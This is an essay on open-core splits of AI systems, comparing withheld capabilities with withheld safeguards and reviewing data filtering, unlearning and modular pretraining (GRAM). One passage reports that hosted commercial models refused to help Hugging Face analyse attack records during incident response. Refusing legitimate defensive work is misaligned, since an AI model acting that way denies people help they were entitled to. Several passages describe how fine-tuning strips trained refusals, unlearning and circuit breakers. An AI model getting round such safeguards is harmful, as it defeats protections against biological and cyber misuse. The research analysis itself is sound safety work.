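# Open-core splits of AI systems: releasing one part and keeping safety-relevant parts proprietary

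## Open-core software and the parts of an AI system

Open core is a business model in which a software company publishes a working program, the core, under an open-source licence and earns its money by selling proprietary additions. Anyone may use, change and share the core without paying. An AI developer could similarly release a model that serves most people's purposes and keep back the parts that bear on safety. Those parts might be capabilities open to misuse, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, or safeguards, such as the filters that screen requests. Withholding a capability is meant to make the public model less dangerous, but a model released without its safeguards is less protected.

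### The free core and the paid additions

Andrew Lampitt coined the term "open core" on his blog in August 2008. In March 2009, he wrote in *Open-Core Licensing* that he had "invented nothing, just articulated it" (Lampitt, 2009). Jaspersoft, which sold reporting software, already used this model, and MySQL, a database company that had relied on support contracts for revenue, had been adding commercial features.

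The free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn (2010), in *Does "Open Core" Actually Differ from Proprietary Relicensing?*, reproduced Lampitt's definition to criticise it. Under that definition, the core is licensed under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and modify a program but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on its source code, the human-readable text of the program, under the same terms. A customer who wants to build the core into a closed product pays a fee to be exempt from this requirement. An annual subscription buys technical support, protection against legal claims and additional features. Kuhn objected that little of this was new. Any open-source business can sell support, and the software company Ximian had sold a closed add-on to its open-source mail program nearly a decade before the term "open core" was used. The remaining distinguishing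 element is the additional features, which only one company can offer.

Open-core vendors sell code that they leave out of the free version, which separates them from two similar businesses. A support firm sells labour, servicing open-source programs that it need not own. A dual-licensing vendor owns its program and sells the same code that it gives away, to customers who pay for a proprietary licence to avoid the obligations of the open one. *Single-Vendor Open Source Firms (and Their Intellectual Property Strategies)* (Riehle, 2020) treats dual licensing as a decision about licences and open core as a decision about which functions to leave out of the free version. Many companies make both decisions at once, which is partly why people confuse the terms.

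A source-available licence lets anyone read the code but withholds some of the rights that open source requires. The Open Source Initiative, which decides which licences count as open source, explains in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* that one of these is the right to use the program for any purpose. The proprietary additions in an open-core product can be source-available, so their code is not always secret.

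Open core also tends to require control over other people's contributions. An outsider who submits a fix holds the copyright in it. If the core is under the GPL, the company receives the fix under the GPL too, and needs the author's permission to include it in a proprietary edition. Companies therefore ask contributors to sign an agreement in advance. Riehle's rule for such firms is that the company alone must be able to offer the project under any licence it likes. He observed in an earlier post, *The Intellectual Property Rights Imperative of Single-Vendor Commercial Open Source*, that MySQL, Sleepycat and Jaspersoft all required contributors to transfer their copyright. He thought a weaker agreement, which lets contributors keep their copyright but gives the company the right to relicense, would be enough and would deter fewer people. Either agreement is unequal, since the company can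 sell the contributor's code under a proprietary licence but the contributor cannot do the same with the company's code. Kuhn expected profit-seeking companies to use this power fully, and disputes over changed licences did follow at several of them.

### GitLab's free and paid editions

GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and propose and test changes to it. The company behind it earns almost all its revenue from subscriptions to paid tiers. It assigns each feature to an edition according to the likely buyer, meaning the person who cares most about that feature. Features for individual programmers go into the open-source edition, and features for managers or executives go into a paid one.

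Sijbrandij (2023), in *Buyer based open core*, gives an example from GitLab, which he co-founded. Merge requests, which are proposals to add a change to a project's main code, are free because every programmer needs them. GitLab charges for formal approval of merge requests because it matters more to whoever is responsible for the whole project. GitLab's *Merge request approvals* describes a slightly finer division today. Users of the free tier can approve a change, but it can be merged without approval. The Premium and Ultimate tiers let a company require approval and name the people who must give it. Ultimate adds a rule that the security team must approve changes with potential vulnerabilities. Customers are therefore paying for the power to enforce a review, which a programmer working alone has little use for.

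GitLab also promises that the free edition will contain everything essential to running a large code-hosting site, with no artificial limit on users or size, and it reports that companies with more than 10,000 users run it. GitLab divides features between the free and paid editions by customers' willingness to pay, not by how dangerous the features are, so an AI developer who wanted to hold back harmful capabilities would need a different rule.

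The line between open and paid code is easy to see in GitLab's software. Its *Guidelines for implementing Enterprise Edition features* tell engineers to put all the paid code in one top-level directory, named "ee", and the company maintains a separate copy of the project without it. The paid code is public, so a competitor can read how compulsory approvals work. The Enterprise Edition licence lets anyone copy and modify the code for development and testing without a subscription, but forbids them to distribute or sell it. GitLab can rely on a licence because its customers are businesses, which mostly obey licences. Someone planning an attack will not be deterred by one, so a developer withholding a dangerous capability has to make it inaccessible.

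GitLab is an exception on contributor agreements because its core carries the MIT licence, which allows anyone, including GitLab, to build the code into a closed product. In November 2017 it stopped asking contributors to the core for a licence agreement, which was unpopular with developers and which members of the Debian project had asked it to drop (GitLab, 2017). These contributors now only certify that they have the right to submit their code. GitLab still requires a signed agreement for contributions to the paid directory (*All contributions subject to the DCO or the CLA*).

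### The model and the system around it

An AI system is harder to divide in this way, partly because it has more kinds of parts. In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 people working on openness in AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), the paper that came out of the meeting, distinguishes the model from the system. The model consists of data, code and weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training that together determine what the model does. The system is what people use, and it includes the model, the machines it runs on, an interface, and often content moderation and usage logs.

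| Part | What it does | Can a developer publish it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies the text, images or other material from which the model learns | Yes, though most frontier developers do not |
| Training code | Prepares the data and runs the process that adjusts the weights | Yes, but rebuilding the model also takes the data and a great deal of computing power |
| Weights | Turn an input into an output | Yes; with software to run them, they are enough to use the model |
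| Post-training | Continues training after the main run, to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests | The data and methods, yes; the effect is in the finished weights and travels with them |
| Input and output filters | Check requests and answers, and block some of them | Yes, but whoever runs the weights decides whether to switch them on |
| Account monitoring | Records use and looks for patterns of abuse, so that the provider can suspend an account | The software, yes; the oversight exists only where someone runs the model as a service |
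| Connected tools | Let the model search the web, run programs or query a database | Yes |

The first four parts make up the model or go into making it, and the last three belong to the system. Both the model and the system can contain safeguards. Trained refusals are in the model's weights, while filters and account suspensions are part of the system. Basdevant and colleagues think safety is better understood as a property of the system, because a model on its own lacks the context to judge a request. For example, the same question about a software flaw may come from an engineer who is fixing it or an attacker who wants to exploit it.

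Each part of an AI system can be open to a different degree. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma make this their main objection to framing the debate as "open" versus "closed". A developer may publish the weights but keep the data private, or document every part without releasing any. Open releases now usually include the weights and little else. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines a model as open if its weights are widely available, even when the data and code are not.

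The term "open source" fits such models badly, though people often use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "open-weight" for most downloadable frontier models, because their developers publish neither the datasets nor the training pipeline. It is also not obvious what counts as a model's source code. The training data is one candidate, since the weights are produced from it much as a finished program is produced from its source. The weights are another, since someone who wants to alter a model normally starts from them and fine-tunes them, that is, trains them further on a smaller set of data. A person with only the weights can run and change the model, but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

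In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, together with the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process) and basic software for connecting tools. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests. The released weights reflect both measures, but the release did not include the protections built into OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI warned that some businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match them. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems and make their own decisions about safety.

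So much of the argument is about weights because anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training, which takes far more computing. Training the larger model in the same release took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, but running it takes a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

### Release is permanent, and weights have no directories

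A developer cannot take published weights back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that anyone can download them, modify them on their own computers and share them. The provider of a hosted model runs it on its own machines and gives users access over the internet, so it can quickly add a filter or cut off an abusive customer. OpenAI acknowledged that if an attacker fine-tuned the gpt-oss models to remove their refusals, the company could not add protections or revoke access. It can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that the correction reaches only those who choose to install it.

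Open-source software is permanent in the same sense. A company can put its next version under stricter terms, but the last open version stays in circulation, and others may start a fork, a separate project built on a copy of the code. A software company mostly loses sales as a result, but when an AI developer discovers after release that a model can help with something dangerous, the harm falls on other people. A developer that withholds a part by mistake can still release it later, but it can't undo a release.

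Weights also lack the internal divisions that make open core practical. Henkel, Baldwin and Shih (2012), in *IP Modularity*, argue that a company which wants to open one part of a product and protect another should make the technical boundary between the parts match the legal one. They describe M-Systems, a maker of flash memory whose customers wanted its driver, the software that lets a device use the memory, to be open source. The driver contained code that M-Systems wanted to keep secret, so the company moved that code onto the memory device and published the thin driver that remained. This was expensive because M-Systems had to rewrite the software, redesign the device and change its production. A single driver would probably have been better engineering. But the split was possible because engineers can tell which lines of a program do what.

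Nobody can read weights that way. The larger gpt-oss model consists of about 117 billion numbers in 36 layers, and training adjusts them together, without reserving one block for chemistry and another for French. Each layer contains 128 "experts", and a component called a router picks four of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Despite the name, the design doesn't assign experts to subjects. The router learns its choices during training, so a developer can't count on removing a subject by deleting an expert. Basdevant and colleagues point out that, similarly, if some of the training data turns out to be fraudulent, there is no trivial way to remove it from the model short of retraining.

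Safeguards such as filters and account monitoring are easier to withhold than capabilities. They are ordinary software outside the weights, so a developer can leave them out of a release with no technical effort. A capability is inside the weights, mixed with everything else the model has learned. To withhold it, the developer has to either prevent the model from acquiring it or find a way to separate it within the weights, as GitLab separates its proprietary code by keeping it in its own directory.

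## Withholding a capability and withholding a safeguard

Suppose a developer has trained a model with extensive knowledge of virology. The model can help a vaccine researcher plan an experiment, but it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The developer hosts it behind a filter that blocks hazardous questions and answers about viruses, and now wants to publish weights. The developer could withhold the virology knowledge, the filter, or both.

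### The two definitions

A developer withholds a capability when it releases a public model that can do less than the one it keeps for approved users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses Model[with-X] for a model that has some dangerous capability X and Model[no-X] for one that lacks it. The paper discusses hosted services, but the notation also suits published weights. For example, anyone could download Model[no-virology], while approved virologists would use Model[with-virology] on the developer's machines. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes this split as existing practice, with the public getting a reduced model and privileged users going through a closed service.

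A developer withholds a safeguard when the public model can do everything the developer's own model can, but the developer does not release some of the protections. In the example, anyone can download Model[with-virology], but the filter runs only on the developer's service.

A skilled outsider can tell the two apart by switching off or training away every protection in the published version. If the model still can't give good help with virology, the developer has withheld a capability. If it can, the knowledge was in the weights all along. A model that has learned to refuse virology questions fails this test, although ordinary users may think it lacks the knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that trained refusals and output filters restrict what a model produces but leave the underlying capability intact. Removing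 refusals can be very cheap. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a 2023 experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing.

A developer can withhold a capability and a safeguard at the same time, as OpenAI did with the gpt-oss models. If a model really lacks virology knowledge, withholding the virology filter hardly matters, though withholding filters on other subjects, such as hacking, still would.

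Even a filter that anyone can switch off may be worth publishing, because some people won't bother to switch it off. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares release policies in a mathematical model that assumes sophisticated attackers will remove any default safeguard. Opportunistic attackers are less persistent, and Commey tries values from 30% to 85% for the share of their misuse that the defaults prevent. The defaults also interfere with legitimate work, reducing the benefit to defenders by 4% to 25%. These ranges are assumptions, since nobody has measured either effect well.

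### Other ways to limit a release

Developers also limit releases in ways that involve neither kind of split. The table applies each plan to the virology model.

| Release plan | What an outsider holds | Help with dangerous virology |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The weights and the filter | Available once the outsider switches the filter off |
| Withheld safeguard | The weights without the filter | Available at once, apart from any refusals trained into the weights |
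| Withheld capability | Weights that lack virology | Poor, unless the outsider restores the knowledge or finds it elsewhere |
| Smaller model | Weights that are weaker at everything | Weaker, by an amount that only testing can show |
| Delayed release | Nothing until a certain date, then the full weights | Available after that date |
| Restrictive licence | The full weights, with a promise not to misuse them | Available to anyone who breaks the promise |
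| Hosted model only | An account that the developer can close | Only what gets past the filter |

A smaller model is weaker at everything, so releasing it in place of a larger one limits the public's access to useful abilities as well as the dangerous one. It may not be much weaker at the dangerous one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested how well gpt-oss-120b resisted tampering, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological know-how.

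Delaying a release changes when the public gets a capability. Commey records that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it, and that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access. A delay can give defenders a head start, but it helps only if they put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. For a virus, that could mean developing and distributing a vaccine.

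A licence restricts what outsiders may do with a model without withholding any part of it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce such terms.

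Hosting gives the developer the most control, including the power to withdraw the model altogether. A hosted model is still more open than one the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls fully closed, which outsiders cannot use at all.

### The argument in five premises

The safety argument for withholding a capability depends on five claims:

1. The developer can separate the dangerous ability from the useful ones.
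2. Outsiders cannot cheaply restore or replace it.
3. The public part remains useful enough for people to choose it.
4. The developer can tell approved users from others, and access does not leak.
5. People trust the owner to draw the line for the stated reason and to keep it there.

If all five hold, the public gets most of the benefits of open weights, and most people who would misuse the dangerous ability don't get it.

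The argument doesn't apply to withheld safeguards. A filter is already separate from the weights, so the first premise is trivially true, but leaving the filter out makes the public model no safer. The second premise is reversed, because safety improves if outsiders can easily replace a missing filter, unlike a missing capability. A developer who withholds a filter on safety grounds needs a different argument, for instance that attackers would study a published filter to learn how to evade it on the hosted service.

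Dangerous virology knowledge is hard to separate from useful virology knowledge. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. A developer might manage to remove virology from a model while preserving unrelated abilities, such as writing French, but vaccine researchers would lose as much help as attackers. The Google DeepMind paper warns that erasing such capabilities entirely could make a model useless to legitimate researchers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, finds a similar trade-off among technical controls. Controls on a model's general abilities are more readily available but less precise, while some controls on a single domain still need research. If no method can separate the dangerous ability from the useful ones,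 the developer has to publish either a model that is bad at biology in general or one that retains the dangerous ability.

Outsiders can get around a withheld capability by fine-tuning the public model to restore it or by using another model that has it. Roland and colleagues report that a few examples can quickly bring back knowledge that a developer has tried to erase from a finished model. Leaving the material out of the training data holds up better, though they expect someone with much more data or computing power to still recover part of the capability. On the biology test that OpenAI gave to gpt-oss, open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well, so one company withholding that ability in August 2025 would have denied people little. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as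 closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Because substitutes are on the way, withholding only delays access, and Commey asks who has to wait. In his model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the probability that it has found one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). An immediate release would raise that probability to 1, an increase of e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, an attacker would have a 61% chance of having found a substitute, and a defender 50%. An immediate release would therefore have added 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender.

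This result does not settle the case for release, because the rates are invented and the result reverses if defenders are quicker. Release would also give almost the whole capability to opportunistic attackers, who lack the money or skill to look for a substitute. Withholding virology could therefore work well against a lone amateur but badly against a state laboratory. Withholding prevents only the marginal risk of release, which is the risk added beyond what people can already do with other tools.

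People also have to want the public part. A programmer will not notice that a model lacks knowledge of viruses, but a hospital laboratory will, and it may download a rival's complete model instead. Partnership on AI raises the same concern about restrictive licences, which may drive users to more open alternatives and reduce investment in the safest models. Users do seem to want recent, capable models. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. If users prefer rival models, the developer will have withheld virology from a model that few people use.

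Whoever controls access to the gated part can mistakenly admit an attacker, which defeats the purpose of the split, or turn away a real virologist, which hinders science. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. It concedes that a check based on professional certificates could exclude legitimate researchers in places that don't issue them, and suggests manual approval in the meantime. The Google DeepMind paper describes a less intrusive option, in which the service checks a person's permission only when they try to use the dangerous capability. Leaks matter more if approved users can download the gated part, because the developer can close a hosted account if its password is shared but can't do anything about a leaked copy of the weights. Partnership on AI notes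 that even a release to a small group carries this risk.

The premise about trust is difficult because developers often have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the same parts of a system. Commey observes that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue, usage data and hold over its customers whether or not it improves security. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, describe how openness can also serve a company's interests, as when Google released its Android operating system openly and attracted app developers and customers without creating new competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has restricted access to virology capabilities because they are dangerous or because drug companies will pay for them.

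The line between what a company releases and what it withholds may also move. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls this position ambiguous, since the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Users can rely less on a promise to publish everything safe if the company decides what counts as safe and keeps adding exceptions. Users who expect this have a reason not to build on the public part, so distrust can undermine the third premise too. An outside body could draw the line instead, although the developer would still have to keep to it.

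### The case for releasing in tiers

Supporters of tiered release argue that models differ so much in the harm they could do that a single rule would either give everyone the most dangerous ones or keep harmless ones from the public. Toh and Jain separate how capable a system may become from who may have it, and they propose three tiers of access. Systems for learning have limited capability and open weights, and people can use them anonymously. Systems for research and development require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Frontier systems cannot be downloaded from the public internet, and vetted organisations use them under agreements that allow for logging and revocation.

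This scheme places a model in the highest tier that any of its features calls for, whether that feature is its capability, autonomy, field of work, or intended use and safety record. A developer can't get the full virology model into the learning tier by calling it educational. But because the scheme classifies whole models, the model's French and programming would go into the restricted tier along with its virology. A capability split would give the developer a second model to put in a lower tier.

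Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, expect that open access will remain appropriate for most systems. For a model that crosses a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank and dbGaP share sensitive health and genetic data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment, without obtaining the weights. Government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, would set the thresholds and tests, so that a release depends on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure.

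This case is strong because a developer cannot undo a release, and Amodei argues that mistakes in biology may be especially hard to recover from. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence takes years even in the best case, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also mentions training models in removable modules as a promising way to make open weights safer.

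The proponents acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. Toh and Jain also accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive but not to end it. Özcan and colleagues wonder whether some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They also point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse from its closed model Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek released a downloadable model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They conclude that developers need common standards. Until those exist, the comparison counts against the premise that outsiders can't replace what one careful company withholds.

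### The case for all or nothing

Advocates of openness and advocates of control together make a serious case against releasing only part of a model, though hardly anyone argues that a developer should either publish the whole model or keep all of it on its own service.

The case for publishing whole models is partly about defence. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 2026, argues that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. An incident recounted by Commey illustrates the point about defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and the company's response team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial hosted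 models refused, apparently because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. This was one case, and Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted systems, with a vetted self-hosted model as a fallback.

Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, objects to a lasting gap between open and closed models, which he thinks would leave everyone renting essential technology from a few companies. He would allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce. For virology, such a measure might be tighter control by suppliers of biological materials. Brooks accepts restrictions on technology that has no plausible lawful use. Virology capabilities have many lawful uses, so on his view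 withholding them would require strong evidence of danger.

The argument for hosting the whole model is that developers fail to foresee some dangers. A developer that removes virology from a model and publishes the rest has acted only on the danger it knows about. If someone later finds that the published weights are good at designing toxins, the developer can't add a filter or close an account, as it could if it hosted the model. Toh and Jain stress that tests before release apply to one version of a model, whereas outsiders can fine-tune it, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the results.

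These arguments suggest that a split could combine the drawbacks of both policies if the removal is clumsy or easy to reverse. Independent virologists would lose a tool they could have run themselves, and the developer would lose control over everything it did publish. If a developer can remove virology cleanly and durably, however, an all-or-nothing rule looks wasteful, because hosting the complete model would deny people open weights for programming and translation because of one subject. Commey's results don't support a universal rule either. Each of the four policies he compares came out best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions: controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

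## Training a capability into a part that can be removed

The most direct way to keep a capability out of a public model is data filtering, which means leaving text on the dangerous subject out of the training data. The developer can publish the resulting model and train a second one for approved users on all the data. Researchers treat this approach as the standard that other ways of separating a capability have to match.

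### Filtering the training data

A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the sorting has to be automatic and use little computing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a filter for biology related to weapons. According to the study's web page, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the filter searched over 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms. It flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. A strict version discards every flagged document. In a milder version, which the researchers used only for the last phase of training, a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) checks the flagged documents and discards a little over half of them. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

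The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and the researchers found no loss of performance in unrelated subjects.

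*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found a smaller effect. Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. That advantage was only 8.7 percentage points to begin with, which left the score little room to fall. General knowledge, prose and code did not suffer significantly. Stricter filtering mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology.

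Filtering whole documents is imprecise. An article about farming may contain two sentences on a pathogen, and the developer must either discard the article or keep the sentences. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead hid individual tokens. Using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, they tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of biology.

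The researchers measured the result by loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. An ordinary model could match the document-filtered model's loss on medical text with about one-thirtieth of the training compute, and the token-filtered model's loss with less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology, and the researchers detected no damage in more distant subjects.

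Filtering becomes expensive when a developer wants several versions of a model, because each combination of subjects needs its own training run. With four sensitive subjects, a developer would need five runs to offer one version without any of them and four versions with one each, and sixteen runs to offer every combination.

An open-core split that gates only one subject needs just two versions of the model, and the developer may not have to train both from scratch. Rathi and Radford suggest publishing the filtered model and continuing to train a private copy on the material that was filtered out. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so they expect this extra training to be fairly efficient for the developer but quite expensive for an attacker. However, an attacker with enough money and the right texts could also train the published model this way.

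### Why removal after training is weaker

Unlearning is further training meant to suppress knowledge in a finished model. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text towards a random pattern while preserving its response to other text. This can sharply lower scores on tests of the hazardous knowledge. But earlier research suggests that fine-tuning tends to change a model's behaviour superficially while leaving its underlying abilities in place, and that more fine-tuning can reverse the change.

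In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They removed biology in different ways, then fine-tuned each version on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. The RMU version took 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens of biology. A version trained without articles labelled as biology took 325 steps, and one that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science took 350.

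Fine-tuning can also undo suppression by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A business could therefore remove the protection just by fine-tuning a public model on its own documents. The same Wikipedia fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

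An unlearned model therefore fails the test for a withheld capability, because a skilled outsider can recover the capability by training away the protection. Unlearning is better understood as a safeguard inside the weights. It may still be worth adding to a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking together resisted some attacks better than either alone.

### One model with removable modules

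Roland and colleagues proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) in July 2026 as a way to get several versions of a model from one training run. Language models are usually transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which relates tokens to one another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. GRAM keeps a full-sized MLP in each layer as the core and adds a much smaller MLP, or module, for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, this part of the layer computes

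output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + m₃·module₃(x) + m₄·module₄(x),

where x is the input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. In a mixture-of-experts model such as gpt-oss, a router learns which experts to use, but in GRAM the label on the training text determines which module runs.

Training consists of showing the model a batch of text, calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss. The results of this calculation are called gradients, and GRAM controls which parameters they update. The table gives the settings for the main experiment, where "core" includes everything the versions share, such as the attention blocks.

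| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module with a probability of 20% | Every part that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, and the core with a probability of 50% |
| Cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp | The core and the matching module | The matching module every time, and the core with a probability of 50% |

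Running a random module on some general text teaches the model to work well with or without modules. Letting virology text adjust the core half the time makes the complete model better at virology, because the core learns to support the module. But it also puts some virology knowledge in the core, where the developer can't remove it.

The developer switches that module off to make a version without virology. For a public release, the developer would delete the module's parameters from the file, so the downloaded copy would not contain them. A keyed model, by contrast, still contains the capability in a locked form.

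In a small trial with children's stories, Roland and colleagues trained a model with modules for four story topics, including alien encounters. They asked it to continue a story about a boy who hears a whirring noise outside his home. With the alien module on, the boy found a small alien in his yard. With it off, the story was still coherent, but the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

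### The compute ratio

Raw losses are hard to compare because some subjects are more predictable than others. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject about a hundred times along the way. They fit a curve to these records,

loss = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each subject. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach any particular loss. The compute ratio is then

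compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss) ÷ (steps the baseline needed to reach its own final loss).

A ratio of 1 means that the tested model predicts text on a subject as well as the fully trained baseline does. A ratio of 0.60 means that it predicts the text only as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. The developer wants a high ratio on subjects the model should keep and a low ratio on a subject being removed.

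Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly towards the end, so the last 40% of training may improve predictions only a little. For example, if α were 0.1 and s₀ were negligible, a model with a ratio of 0.60 would have a loss only about 5% above the baseline's. A ratio of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost 40% of its knowledge or would answer 60% of questions correctly.

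By this measure, 0.60 looks like modest removal. Rathi and Radford's figures would be roughly 0.03 for document filtering and less than 0.0002 for token filtering. The comparison is loose, because they calculated equivalent compute from a series of models of different sizes and stripped unrelated words from their medical test texts. Roland and colleagues averaged the loss over whole papers, including the ordinary English that any model learns from general text. In their example sentences, switching off a module mainly raised the loss on specialist words, such as "latency" in virology and "fission" in nuclear physics. The average may therefore understate how much specialist knowledge the model has lost, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the model would still help with a dangerous experiment.

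### Results on four technical subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general training data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp contributed about 40 million tokens each, with Lisp standing in for a specialised or private body of code. The general data included papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that the test would measure knowledge of the subject rather than familiarity with the layout of scientific papers.

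GRAM closely matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. With the virology module on, the model's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions, while GRAM produced them all with the compute of one run. A developer with one gated subject would save less, replacing two runs with one.

A simpler method did about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on the general data only, froze it, and then trained a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter for each subject. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that modifies the output of the frozen ones. This method has an advantage over GRAM for an open-core release, because no part of the public model has been trained on virology text. The developer keeps the gated adapter as a small separate file.

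GRAM did better than LoRA when approved users needed several subjects at once. Its virology score held up with all four modules on, whereas the LoRA model got worse at everything with all four adapters on. The researchers warn that their experiment favoured adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn from much larger amounts of specialist text.

To check that a subject was really gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages about it, or about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while an unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost. In the trial with children's stories, which used less fine-tuning, the unlearned model's compute ratio on removed topics rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.87 for the filtered models and from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM.

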